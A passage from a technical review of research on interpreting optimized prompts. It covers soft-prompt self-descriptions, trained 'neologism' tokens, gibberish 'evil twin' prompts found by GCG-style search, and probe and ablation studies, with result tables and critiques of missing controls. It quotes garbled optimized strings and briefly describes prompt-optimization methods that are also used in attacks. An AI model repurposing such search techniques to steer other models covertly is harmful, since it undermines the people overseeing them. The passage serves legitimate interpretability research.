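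Even the successful descriptions contained made-up details. One described an assistant that only pays compliments, but added that it was "very judgmental about carbs". Descriptions from Qwen2.5, a Chinese company's model, switched into Chinese partway through. Hu's group say that models' ability to verbalize soft prompts is not well understood, and that the results may reflect a model's own biases. SALVE's scoring can remove a sentence that makes the data less probable, but it may leave in a made-up detail that doesn't. Most of the group's experiments also began with a written instruction, so there was a sentence to recover.

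In a newer approach that doesn't rely on official task descriptions, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. It doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful when a person reads them, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and the researchers used them to look for hidden problems in Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, test and deploy tools for examining activations directly, because newer models can solve more problems without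 writing out their reasoning.

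## Does the description work when it replaces the prompt?

The substitution test is simplest when the whole prompt is a single trained vector that behaves like a word. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed training such words, which they call neologisms. They assume that people and language models use different concepts, so a familiar English word for something a model does will often mislead. They accept that ordinary language may describe any such concept, but expect some of the descriptions to be long and cumbersome.

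A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked a model what its new words meant and then tested the answers as prompts.

### Teaching a frozen model a new word

They added a token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and trained only that token's embedding. Each training example paired an ordinary question and the request "Give me a ~word answer", where ~word stands for the new token, with a reply from a stronger model. The stronger model wrote its reply by following an instruction such as "Flatter the user in your answer as much as possible", which was left out of the training data. They did this for seven words, each standing for a different kind of response and trained on 2,100 examples.

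Each example also included a rejected reply of the kind Gemma writes by default. Call the wanted reply y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. For any reply y, let r(y) be its log-probability under the model with the trained word, minus its log-probability under the original model. Training minimizes

−log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]) − log σ(β r(y⁺))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. The first term shrinks as the wanted reply gains on the default one, and the second shrinks as the wanted reply becomes more probable in its own right.

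The result is a soft prompt one vector long, but it sits inside a sentence, so people can ask the model about it in plain English. Hewitt and colleagues call the model's answer a self-verbalization, and they call the substitution test plug-in evaluation. They tested two kinds of description, a synonym that goes straight into "Give me a … answer" and a longer instruction. To get the instruction, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the new word, such as what ~word responses are like, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger Google model, condense the replies into a prompt.

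### How much of the behavior came back

They scored each prompt on 100 new questions by how much of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training data it closed. For example, Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training data averaged 1.2. Answers with the learned word averaged 1.9 sentences, so the word closed 41.0 of the 41.7-sentence gap, or 98%.

| Kind of response | Learned word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
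|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Long text | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did nearly as well as the learned words, but results varied a lot from case to case. Answers averaged 1,046 words with the learned word for long text and 1,061 with its description. Both fell far short of the training data's 1,512, but the description reproduced the learned word's effect, which is what this test checks.

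The description of the "like" word did much worse. "Like" made up 9.3% of the words in answers with the learned word, 3.1% with the description, and 0.3% normally. The description's instructions were to use fillers such as "like", but also short sentences and a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone".

Single synonyms mostly failed. Their average is 25%, largely because "statement" cut answers to 7.0 sentences. Without "statement", the average for the first synonym is 15%.

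### Where the descriptions came from

The odd word "solitary" probably comes from the embedding that training started with. The "like" word started as a copy of the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the trained word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short text started at "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These synonyms match the starting words better than the learned behavior.

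The ordinary English word "accurate" serves as an accidental control. Asking for an "accurate" answer shortened Gemma's answers from 787 words to 597, closing 27% of the gap. "Exact" closed 36%, so most of its effect may come from its resemblance to "accurate", which needed no training.

A model's synonyms for a learned word don't always resemble the word that training started from. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words on Mistral 7B, both starting from "general". The model's synonyms included "brief" and "succinct" for the word meaning a short answer, and "childlike" and "simple" for the word meaning an answer suited to schoolchildren. When asked to describe the second word, the model also produced made-up terms such as "poornessily", which Park and colleagues suspect were attempts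 at the new word itself. They didn't put any of the synonyms back into the prompt.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested the influence of the starting word directly. They trained a word to stand for reckless advice about extreme sports in each of three models with 27 to 32 billion weights, starting from "thing". They then asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym of the trained word, and 90 times for one of an untrained copy of "thing". All three models most often called the copy an "object". For the trained word, Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", with a few like "risky" and "careless". Gemma's were "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", much as for the untrained copy. Despite these poor descriptions, the models could use the trained word correctly. All three were at least 93% accurate when a question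 used it to ask whether an answer showed the trait, or which of two answers showed more of it.

With the long descriptions, Gemini may have worked out the instruction from Gemma's behavior. Every question to Gemma included "Give me a ~word answer", so the replies displayed the behavior as well as describing it. One reply called flattery responses "almost robotic, and often overly formal", which is wrong, but many of the replies also praised the person asking. Gemini's summary then included a request for "a direct, warm compliment", which closed 100% of the gap. Hewitt's group suggest something similar may have happened with "like", which Gemma used constantly in its replies.

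If so, the successful description came from an outside observer. That doesn't make the description less accurate, but it weakens the claim that Gemma can report what the word means. One could test this by giving Gemini only ordinary answers produced with the learned word, without any questions about its meaning, and scoring the instruction it writes.

### Asking for a "lack" answer

Hewitt and colleagues' best-known result comes from an informal experiment with another word trained to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "no", "lack", "absence" and seven others. They tried "lack" even though it seemed to have little to do with short answers.

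Adding "Give me a lack answer" after each question cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, it named mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat." The phrase also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt's group call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that seems unrelated to another word when people read it but produces similar behavior in models.

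The experiment shows that the phrase shortens answers in both models. It is less clear whether "lack" means the same as the learned word. "Lack" closed about 65% of the gap, compared with 98% for the learned word in the main experiment. Gemini never received the trained vector, so its short answers can only be a response to the English phrase.

That response has ordinary explanations. A "lack answer" could suggest an answer with something missing, which is close to a short one. The phrase is also bad English, and a model might respond briefly to any strange word in that position. One could test this by putting many other odd words there, such as "gravel" or "Tuesday", and checking whether "lack" shortens answers more than they do. Hewitt and colleagues don't report such a test.

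Their list of other synonyms for single-sentence answers is a partial substitute. Asking for a "record" answer left the average at 42.8 sentences, and asking for a "citation" answer reduced it only to 37.1. So an odd noun in that position doesn't always shorten answers, even when Gemma generated it as a synonym. But "text" reduced the average to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack" did. These few words are also a poor sample of odd words, since Gemma generated them all as synonyms for the same thing.

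Africa and Holmes made a similar comparison in a different setting. They used single words as the entire system prompt and measured how much each one raised the probability of reckless answers relative to safe ones. In OLMo, the trained word raised this relative probability, but every other one-word prompt, including "thing", had a similar effect. Without these controls, the result would have looked like evidence that the trained word carried the trait.

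### Describing the task without the prompt

A description can also work because the procedure for writing it is good at producing prompts. This happened in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, a September 2026 study of object detection that condensed a model's image descriptions into an instruction. A control instruction, made from descriptions written without the soft prompt, did almost as well as the one made with it. The original model followed both instructions without a soft prompt. The table also includes other prompts for comparison. The scores measure how well the model's boxes match the labelled objects, from 0 to 100, averaged over 20 collections of images.

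| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects only | 10.8 |
| Names and handwritten instructions | 11.3 |
| Description made without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Description made with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

The soft prompt improved on the object names by 3.9 points, its description by 1.7, and the control by 1.4. That leaves 0.3 points of the description's gain for information from the soft prompt, or about 8% of the soft prompt's own gain. Without subtracting the control's gain, the share would be 44%.

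Even the average gain of 0.3 points may be noise. Keeping the soft prompt active during the description step raised scores on ten collections by an average of 1.9 points and lowered them on the other ten by an average of 1.4. When the researchers retrained soft prompts from three random seeds, the scores on a collection typically varied by 28% of their mean. The larger gain on aerial images is more promising, but it comes from only two of the 20 collections.

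The control did well because the model could see the training images and knew the names of the objects. Asking a model to describe what to look for in sample images is a reasonable way to write a prompt, even without a soft prompt to interpret. Other descriptions can also work without information from the learned prompt if the model writing them sees sample inputs, label names, or a question that hints at the task. A substitution test therefore needs a baseline description written by the same procedure but without the learned prompt. Only an improvement over that baseline can be attributed to information from the learned prompt.

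The baseline matters more when the describing model could produce a similar instruction without the new word. The questions used to train the flattery word contain nothing about flattery, so a description written without the word would be unlikely to mention compliments. The baseline is more important for short answers, where even the word "accurate" had an effect. Hewitt's group already had part of the data for this baseline, because they also put nearly the same questions to Gemma without the new word. They gave both sets of replies to Gemini for comparison, but didn't report scores for an instruction based only on the replies produced without the word.

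In a smaller experiment, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* compared a model's descriptions of soft prompts that made it add or multiply a list of numbers. When asked about the trained vectors alone, the model wrote fragments in unrelated scripts. When the question also included a list such as "53, 93", it could often name the task. With an addition prompt, it described finding the sum of 53 and 93, and in another reply it wrote "Multiply 53 by 93." The numbers were the same, so the difference between the descriptions can't have come from them, though the questions were also worded differently. The descriptions were sometimes wrong. With the prompt for adding one-digit numbers, the model gave the correct sum 96% of the time but often described its task as continuing a sequence.

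### What success and failure can mean

If a description works in place of the learned prompt, it is sufficient to produce the measured behavior, but the two may still be different instructions. The clearest example is the word learned for wrong answers, whose description scored 127%. The word was trained on replies to an instruction to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, but the description tells the model to answer with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. A judge rating how wrong the answers were gave 9.3 out of 10 with this description and 7.8 with the learned word. A fluent false answer and a line of gibberish can both score highly on this measure, though a reader could easily tell them apart.

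The short-text description has a milder version of the same fault. Its answers averaged 23 words, compared with 54 for the learned word, and the scoring counts this overshoot as success. Capping scores at 100% would lower the average for the long descriptions from 83% to 78%. It would be better to compare the answers themselves, for instance by measuring the KL divergence between the outputs produced with the learned word and those produced with its description.

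Changing the surrounding sentence can also distinguish a learned word from its description. Five of the learned words closed 101% of the gap on average in the sentence used for training, but only 75% with other wordings, such as "Answer in a ~word manner". When Hewitt and colleagues trained the words on a wider range of sentences, the 75% rose to 96%. An ordinary English adjective wouldn't need this training, so the first version of each word was partly tied to one phrase. A description that fits the word in "Give me a ~word answer" may not fit it elsewhere.

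Failure is also ambiguous, because the description may be accurate but the model bad at following text. Hewitt's group defined the "like" word for several models with ten written examples instead of training it. This closed 13% of the gap for Gemma and 140% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemma's 32% with the written description could therefore reflect its difficulty following text as well as a poor description.

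A correct description of a task can fail as a prompt. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave open models three worked examples of XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Adding the name "XOR" raised accuracy substantially more than adding a correct explanation of the rule. Berthon and colleagues suggest that the name works because it appears so often in the models' training texts about the operation. For the opposite operation, XNOR, which is much rarer in print, neither the name nor the explanation helped.

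When a description works poorly as a prompt, either the description is bad or the model is bad at following it. Testing the original instruction on the same model helps separate the two. That test made the translator's 32% look less poor. Park and colleagues ran it for their two words. For short answers, the instruction used to write the training data closed 94.8% of the gap, and the learned word closed 95.5%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the instruction closed 85.7% and the word 69.2%. Mistral can clearly follow both instructions, so if a description of either word failed badly, the description would probably be at fault. The equivalent test for Gemma is to ask it to use "like" as much as possible and count how often it does. Hewitt and colleagues don't report that figure.

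## Do unreadable word prompts mean the same as the readable prompts they match?

The search for evil twins starts with an ordinary instruction and looks for gibberish that can replace it, whereas the earlier cases started with a learned prompt and then described it in English. This means we already know what the original prompt means. *Prompts have evil twins* found that the gibberish often matched the original's effect on the model's answers better than a sensible English paraphrase did. This gives us reason to doubt that two prompts mean the same thing just because the model answers them in the same way.

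### Finding a twin

The researchers gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a readable prompt p\* and sampled 100 answers, d₁ to d₁₀₀. They then searched for the prompt p that makes those answers most probable, by minimizing

−Σᵢ log Pr(dᵢ | p)

This also minimizes the KL divergence between the two prompts, as estimated from the same answers:

(1/100) Σᵢ [log Pr(dᵢ | p\*) − log Pr(dᵢ | p)]

The first term in the brackets doesn't depend on p, so the estimate falls only when the answers become more probable under p. The search therefore requires only the answers produced by p\*, not p\* itself.

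GCG, the token-swapping method, started from either arbitrary tokens (a "cold" search) or a readable guess from GPT-4 (a "warm" search). GPT-4 had seen the answers and suggested prompts that could have produced them. On 100 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training chat models, cold searches came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess 54% of the time, nearly a tie. Warm searches came closer than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time and closer than cold searches 90% of the time.

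The best-known example is the prompt "Describe the star formation process." The full results list three different GPT-4 guesses for it, along with the strings that various searches found.

| Prompt | Source | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| What is the star formation process? | GPT-4 | 0.7 |
| D CreensiveSeqarfuce describing star\* formed monde | warm search with a fluency penalty | 3.5 |
| Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect | warm search | 4.4 |
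| stronom hoofnaragotequectionroduction simaterial formed | cold search | 5.3 |
| Describe the process by which a star is formed. | GPT-4 | 13.2 |
| What leads to the creation of new stars? | GPT-4 | 16.3 |

The divergence is summed over all the tokens in an answer. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical answer to the original prompt is about 80 times less probable under the garbled string, and 16.3 means it is about 12 million times less probable under the paraphrase. If an answer is 100 tokens long, each token is on average about 4% less probable under the string and 15% less probable under the paraphrase.

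*Prompts have evil twins* highlights a comparison in which a gibberish prompt scored 4.4 and a GPT-4 guess scored 16.3 (lower is better). Another GPT-4 guess scored 0.7, better than any of the gibberish prompts, so whether gibberish does better here depends on which guess it is compared with.

### Why gibberish can beat a paraphrase

Some of GPT-4's guesses are poor paraphrases because it saw only the answers and sometimes mistook a detail in them for part of the request. When the original prompt was "Write a review for a book of your choice", GPT-4 guessed that the prompt asked for a review of *The Master and Margarita*. That guess scored 26.5, while a garbled string containing "book" and "review" scored 3.6.

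For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which leaves out the number. The guess scored 19.4, and the unreadable prompt, "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", scored 3.7 (lower is better). "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the unreadable prompt's better score is partly because it is closer in meaning to the original prompt.

But good paraphrases can also score badly. "Calculate 7 multiplied by 5" has a divergence of 4.7 from "Calculate 7 times 5", although the two ask for the same thing. Changing "is" to "was" in "What is the major cause of the ice age?" gives a divergence of 2.2. This is probably because a chat model often repeats the wording of a question in its answer, so a synonym in the prompt changes the words of the answer but not its content. This would also explain why the best guess about stars was the one that kept the phrase "star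 formation process".

An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose the original prompt always leads to a correct answer about stars, which opens with "Star formation begins" 90% of the time and "New stars appear" 10% of the time. A paraphrase leads to the same correct answers with these proportions reversed. Its KL divergence from the original is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

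Now suppose a garbled string makes the model write about film stars one time in five but otherwise keeps the original proportions. Each correct answer is then 0.8 times as probable as before, so the divergence is ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. By this measure, the garbled string is much closer to the original than the paraphrase is, even though the paraphrase never leads the model to the wrong subject. This is because wrong answers that the original never produces affect the divergence only by taking probability away from the right ones.

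KL divergence therefore measures whether two prompts produce the same outputs, not whether they mean the same thing.

A model can also reach matching outputs in different ways. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* compared unreadable prompts with the readable originals they match, layer by layer, by converting each layer's activations at the last token into word probabilities. In models trained to follow instructions, the two prompts gave similar probabilities in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and converged again only near the end.

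The same study suggests that close twins are hard to find for some models. The researchers searched for twins of 1,200 prompts on each of 17 small open models and kept the results with a divergence of at most 10, which left between 44% and 96% of the prompts, depending on the model. A divergence of 10 is a loose match, more than twice the divergence between "times" and "multiplied by" in the Vicuna example.

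### Where a twin gets its words

Warm searches often keep words from GPT-4's guess. For "Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform", the guess was a request for an example of "a data model for a driver on a car-sharing service", and it scored 15.9. The twin surrounds "data model for a driver on a care" with junk and scores 1.6. A cold search for the same prompt got no lower than 26.7. Its string contains "DriveOwner" but nothing about sharing a car. The cold string is also visibly shorter, and having less room may partly explain its worse score.

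Leftover words can't be the whole explanation, however, because cold searches start with none and still find related words, often in pieces or in other languages. The cold string for star formation includes "stronom", "material" and "formed". The one for "Calculate 7 times 5" includes "Seven", "times" and "fünf" (German for "five"). In these cases the search found the topic using only the answers, and a patient reader could work out much of it from the string.

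For some prompts, neither cold nor warm searches found a good match. For example, "I started eating healthier" is a remark rather than a task, and both searches ended with a divergence of about 24.

### Giving the twins to other models

A twin's effect might depend on some quirk of the model used to find it. To test this, the researchers gave 100 twins found with Vicuna-7B to a range of other models. GPT-4 then rated from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 twins and GPT-4 for 62. Every model got the top rating for more than half the twins except Claude 3 Haiku, which got it for 36.

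These ratings are closer to a test of meaning than KL divergence is, because a response can use different words and still get full marks. They show that many twins convey the request, even to models with different vocabularies and training, but that many do not. Vicuna-7B earned the top rating for only 71 of the 100 twins, although the search optimized all of them for that model. Seven of its responses got the lowest rating, for not answering the prompt at all.

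Readable keywords in the twins could also explain transfer. If a twin contains "aerate soil" and "ways", a capable chat model can treat it as a badly typed question. Rating the responses to a few keywords alone from each twin would show how much the rest of the string adds, but the published comparison has no such control.

Strings transferred better from large models to small ones than from small to large. In the Pythia family, strings found with the 6.9-billion-weight model had an average divergence of 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest one, which has 70 million weights. For strings found with the smallest model, the average rose from 13.3 on that model to 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-weight one. These searches were all cold and the matches were poor to begin with, so the good transfer from large to small shows only that poor matches did not get worse.

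### Asking the search for readable text

If so many strings produce similar answers, it should be possible to find a readable one. *Prompts have evil twins* tried two ways to do this. One was a fluency penalty, which lowers the loss when the prompt is probable text. On 70% of prompts, the string found with the penalty was further from the original than the ordinary warm twin was. The penalized strings had fewer odd characters but were still not sentences.

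The other way was to limit the search to tokens that occur in English text, which removed about 15,000 of the 32,000. This made no significant difference to the match, and the search still produced strings like "agua two common electdk insulatinguls".

Patel's group had similar trouble with their reward for low perplexity, so readability and performance might seem to conflict. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the fault lies in how researchers pose the problem. Many prompts q can lead to an answer a, and a search that looks only at Pr(a | q) has no reason to prefer a sensible one. They suggest sampling prompts according to how probable they are given the answer:

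Pr(q | a) ∝ Pr(a | q) · Pr(q)

The last factor is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. Taking logarithms turns it into a fluency penalty with a weight of 1, compared with 0.05 in *Prompts have evil twins*.

They also use a different search, which starts with a question written by a model they trained to write questions from answers. The search then proposes replacing, inserting or deleting tokens. It accepts or rejects each change at random, but is more likely to accept changes that raise the joint probability of the question and answer. On 371 trivia questions, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this produced far more fluent prompts than GCG, and the correct answer was only slightly less probable than with the original question.

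Even with the same full-weight penalty, GCG still produced strings like "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" when it started from random tokens. Its prompts were much more fluent when it started from the backward model's question, though usually still less fluent than the new method's. So at least some of the gibberish in earlier work probably came from the search method rather than from any need for unreadable prompts.

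A readable prompt can still mean something different from the original. One original question was who won the 2018 French Grand Prix, and the target answer was Sebastian Vettel. The new method found "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century", which also led the model to answer "Sebastian Vettel". A single name is too little evidence to identify the question behind it. The 100 long answers used to find evil twins are much better evidence, which may be why the twins so often stay on topic.

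### Strings that models can translate back

The garbled sentences that Duan and colleagues produced match their originals in a different way, because models can translate them back. For an original text S, the group searched for the string x that maximizes

Σ log Pr(S | x, t)

where t is an instruction such as "translate this into natural language", and the sum runs over instructions and two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. This comes closer to testing meaning, because the string has to preserve what the text says. The shuffled words that the search started from also had exclamation marks mixed in.

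Models could often reverse the process, reproducing the original word for word in 56% of cases for short invented facts and 66% for easy mathematics problems.

Duan's group then replaced the original text with the strings and asked questions about them in plain English. The invented facts were about companies and people that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. The table shows average accuracy for five models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-4o.

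| Text given to the model | Invented facts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Searched string | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words and exclamation marks | 54% | 27% |

The strings found by search recovered 82.0% of the original accuracy on the facts and 61.6% on the mathematics. Duan and colleagues conclude that the strings contain features that models in general can use, and are not a glitch in particular models.

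The last row of the table shows that the shuffled words alone, before any search, recovered about 55% and 30%. On the invented facts, leftover keywords therefore account for most of the success. For example, one text said that EcoGardens had launched a new sustainable packaging initiative, and one question was which company had launched it. The string still contains the name "EcoGardens", so the model can answer without understanding how the words fit together.

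The mathematics problems are a better test because the model has to know which number belongs to what. The search doubled accuracy compared with the shuffled words, so it added something beyond the words themselves. It may have put some words in a more helpful order or added hints about how they relate. It also replaced some words with related ones from other languages. In the EcoGardens string, "nouvelles" seems to stand for "new" and "packstoff" for "packaging".

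Duan and colleagues also compared their strings with shortened versions of the mathematics problems that kept only the most influential tokens, in their original order. With 70% of the tokens, Llama-3-70B got 24% of the problems right, compared with 75% for the searched strings. The comparison is unfair, so this gap is not strong evidence against the keyword explanation. In the published example, a girl collects seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The shortened version leaves out the 14, which makes the problem impossible to solve, while the searched string contains all three numbers.

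### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan's group also used the strings as training data. They had GPT-4 shorten the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, then searched for an unreadable version of each instruction and left the answers in plain English. They trained three base models on this set and compared them with the same models trained on the readable instructions.

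GPT-4o judged responses from the models trained on unreadable instructions against responses from those trained on readable ones. The models trained on unreadable instructions won 49.78% of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B. A score of 50% would be a tie, so the unreadable instructions were about as good for training as the readable ones.

But a model can learn a lot from the answers alone. On MixEval, a test built from existing question sets, Gemma scored 0.605 after training on either kind of instruction and 0.582 after training on the same answers with no instructions. The gap was also small for Llama-3-8B, which scored 0.547 with unreadable instructions and 0.516 with none. The unreadable instructions made a large difference only for Llama-3-70B, which scored 0.748 with them and 0.631 without. That difference could come from keywords, which are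 enough to connect an answer with its topic. The group compared the strings with random tokens and with empty instructions, but not with shuffled words, a control that was very informative in the question-answering tests.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the strings have regularities of their own. Four models trained on unreadable mathematics problems solved 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% after training on readable versions. The models evidently learned something about reading such strings, which could be a general skill at ignoring noise or familiarity with the kind of noise this search produces.

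So the strings do hold usable meaning, but most of it seems to come from recognizable words, either left over from the original or found by the search. *Evil twins are not that evil* analyzed garbled prompts token by token and reached a similar view. Duan and colleagues also expect that the same string might not act like the sentence it came from when placed in an unrelated context.

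## What do probes and ablations show about a prompt's content?

Researchers use probes and ablations to look for the parts of a prompt that produce a model's outputs, because comparing outputs doesn't reveal them. A probe is a small classifier that detects some property from a model's activations. An ablation removes or alters part of the prompt, or some of the activations, to measure what changes.

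A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but the model may not use that information, and the prompt may not have put it there. If an ablation changes the output, the output depended on the deleted part, but it may still be unclear how. For example, deleting "URL" from a garbled prompt might ruin the answer, but the word is equally necessary in "Write a URL" and "Explain what a URL is", which are different instructions. So neither result is enough to show that a prompt carries a particular instruction.

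### What a probe finds without a trained prompt

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for single units in RoBERTa's feed-forward layers whose activations predict the answer to a classification task. The activations at a soft prompt's positions depend on the input that follows, because RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions. For each unit, they averaged the activation at a soft-prompt position over the training data, then took activations above that average to predict one label and activations below it to predict the other. On the reviews in SST-2, the best unit was right 91.6% of the time, almost as often as the whole model with its soft prompt (91.8%).

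Most of the information about sentiment was available before anyone trained a prompt, so finding it with a trained soft prompt doesn't show that training taught the prompt to make the model detect sentiment. When Wang and colleagues used random vectors as the prompt, the best unit still predicted sentiment correctly 78.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% with a handwritten prompt and 52.8% in a network with random weights. On two topic-classification tasks, the best units did at most three points better with trained prompts than with random ones.

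Adding random noise to the activations of these units tests whether the model uses them. The noise lowered accuracy much more than noise in randomly chosen units did. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, noise in the units found with film reviews lowered accuracy more than noise in units found with unrelated tasks. Noise in these units also lowered the accuracy of models adapted by two other methods, which train small parts of the network instead of a prompt.

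The units therefore matter for the task, but they are part of the model rather than specific to any one prompt. This fits the selection account, in which a soft prompt activates a skill the model already has. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) also found task-specific units in T5. But we can't tell from these units which instruction a prompt carries, because "judge the reviewer's overall opinion" and "judge the last sentence" would probably both rely on them.

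### Deleting tokens from unreadable strings

Hard prompts are easier to ablate because one can delete a token and run the model again. *Evil twins are not that evil* did this with 208 strings of ten tokens each. The researchers had the base model Pythia-6.9B continue unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, then used a version of GCG to find strings that led to exactly the same continuations. They deleted tokens from each string one at a time for as long as the continuation stayed the same.

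The strings could be shortened in 73% of cases, by 2.6 tokens on average. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and other non-words made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the remaining ones. Some of the deleted tokens were probably there only because the search had to fill ten positions.

One string consists of "pulls proper Ryan SP 184 critics Mat", an unprintable character, "embry" and an opening quotation mark. Pythia continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The original text was the end of a sentence introducing a quotation from a critic at *Slant Magazine*. The researchers could delete "proper", "SP", "184", "Mat" and the unprintable character, leaving "pulls Ryan critics embry" and the quotation mark.

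Much of what remains makes sense once the output is known. The quotation mark leads the model to start a quotation, and "critics" makes a verdict on a film likely. "Ryan" may stand in for the critic's name. "Pulls" and "embry" have no obvious role, although deleting either changes the continuation. The string doesn't mention a mess or tell the model to write a review, and it works more like the start of a magazine article than a request.

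The researchers then tried replacing each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in Pythia's training data. The results suggest that the tokens fall roughly into four kinds.

| Kind of token | If deleted | If replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded | Same continuation | Not tested |
| Filler | Different continuation | Many unrelated tokens work |
| Keyword | Different continuation | A few tokens work, often related ones |
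| Last token | Almost always a different continuation | Almost nothing else works |

Half of the tokens had 15 or fewer working substitutes, but the average was 303 because fillers can have very many. Working substitutes included "Irish" for "Ireland" and "Iran" for "Tehran". The last token usually leads naturally into the continuation, as the quotation mark does. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the strings never occur in the training data, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as those in ordinary text.

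Some replacements changed the output in a way that made sense. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changed the output from a phrase about the largest city in Arizona to one about the largest city in Canada. Such a replacement is better evidence of content than a deletion because it shows what the model uses the word for. But such clear cases are not typical. Among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new token was closer in meaning to the continuation's new word than to its old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

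The strings are also more than lists of keywords, because shuffling the tokens almost always stopped them from producing the continuation, even when the last token stayed in place. The researchers suspect this is partly because shuffling breaks up short sequences, such as the pieces of a single word.

### Picking out the important tokens by eye

The four researchers also labelled tokens as important or unimportant by intuition. Tokens they called important had a median of 2 working substitutes, while the others had a median of 35 in the full results (15 in the paper's text). In a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed on 63% and at least three agreed on 90%. Coin tosses would have given about 13% and 63%.

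However, the labellers could see the continuation while they labelled. "Critics" is an obvious choice for someone who knows that the output is about a film. Predicting the output from the string alone would be much harder, and is closer to what someone has to do with an unknown prompt. The labels show that the important tokens often have a recognizable link to the output, but not that people can read the strings.

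The experiment also provides little evidence about instructions, because the original texts were unfinished sentences and Pythia isn't trained to follow requests. The researchers repeated it with OLMo-7B-Instruct, which is, but they used the same kind of text. Only 27% of the strings from that run contained an unneeded token, so the share of unneeded tokens may be lower in chat models.

### How deletion tests go wrong

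Deletion tests can miss a part that matters if another part does the same job. Suppose two vectors in a soft prompt each add 3 points to a model's score for treating its input as a sentiment task, and the model does the task whenever the total is at least 3. If either vector is removed, the model still does the task, so neither seems to matter, but removing both stops it. If the model needed 6 points, removing either vector would stop it, and each would seem to carry the whole instruction.

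This problem is also common in ordinary English. *Evil twins are not that evil* pruned the original Wikipedia texts in the same way and deleted 61% of the tokens on average without changing the continuation. One text ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued "of which would come from the Treasury". Deleting "the Government for" didn't change the continuation. Those words are clearly meaningful, but the rest of the text was enough to produce "Treasury". A garbled token may therefore also have content even if deleting it doesn't change the continuation.

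Their method retests the string after each deletion, so it won't remove both of two tokens that can replace each other. But when several deletions are possible, it picks one at random, so chance can determine which token survives and looks necessary.

*Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* used a finer measure than whether the continuation stays the same. For a prompt p, the influence of token i is

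sᵢ = KL(p ‖ p₋ᵢ)

where p₋ᵢ is the prompt without that token. The researchers trained a small model on children's stories, with whole words as tokens, so that its optimized prompts would at least consist of real words. One original prompt was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its most influential tokens were the full stop (14.8) and "Tom" (7.7).

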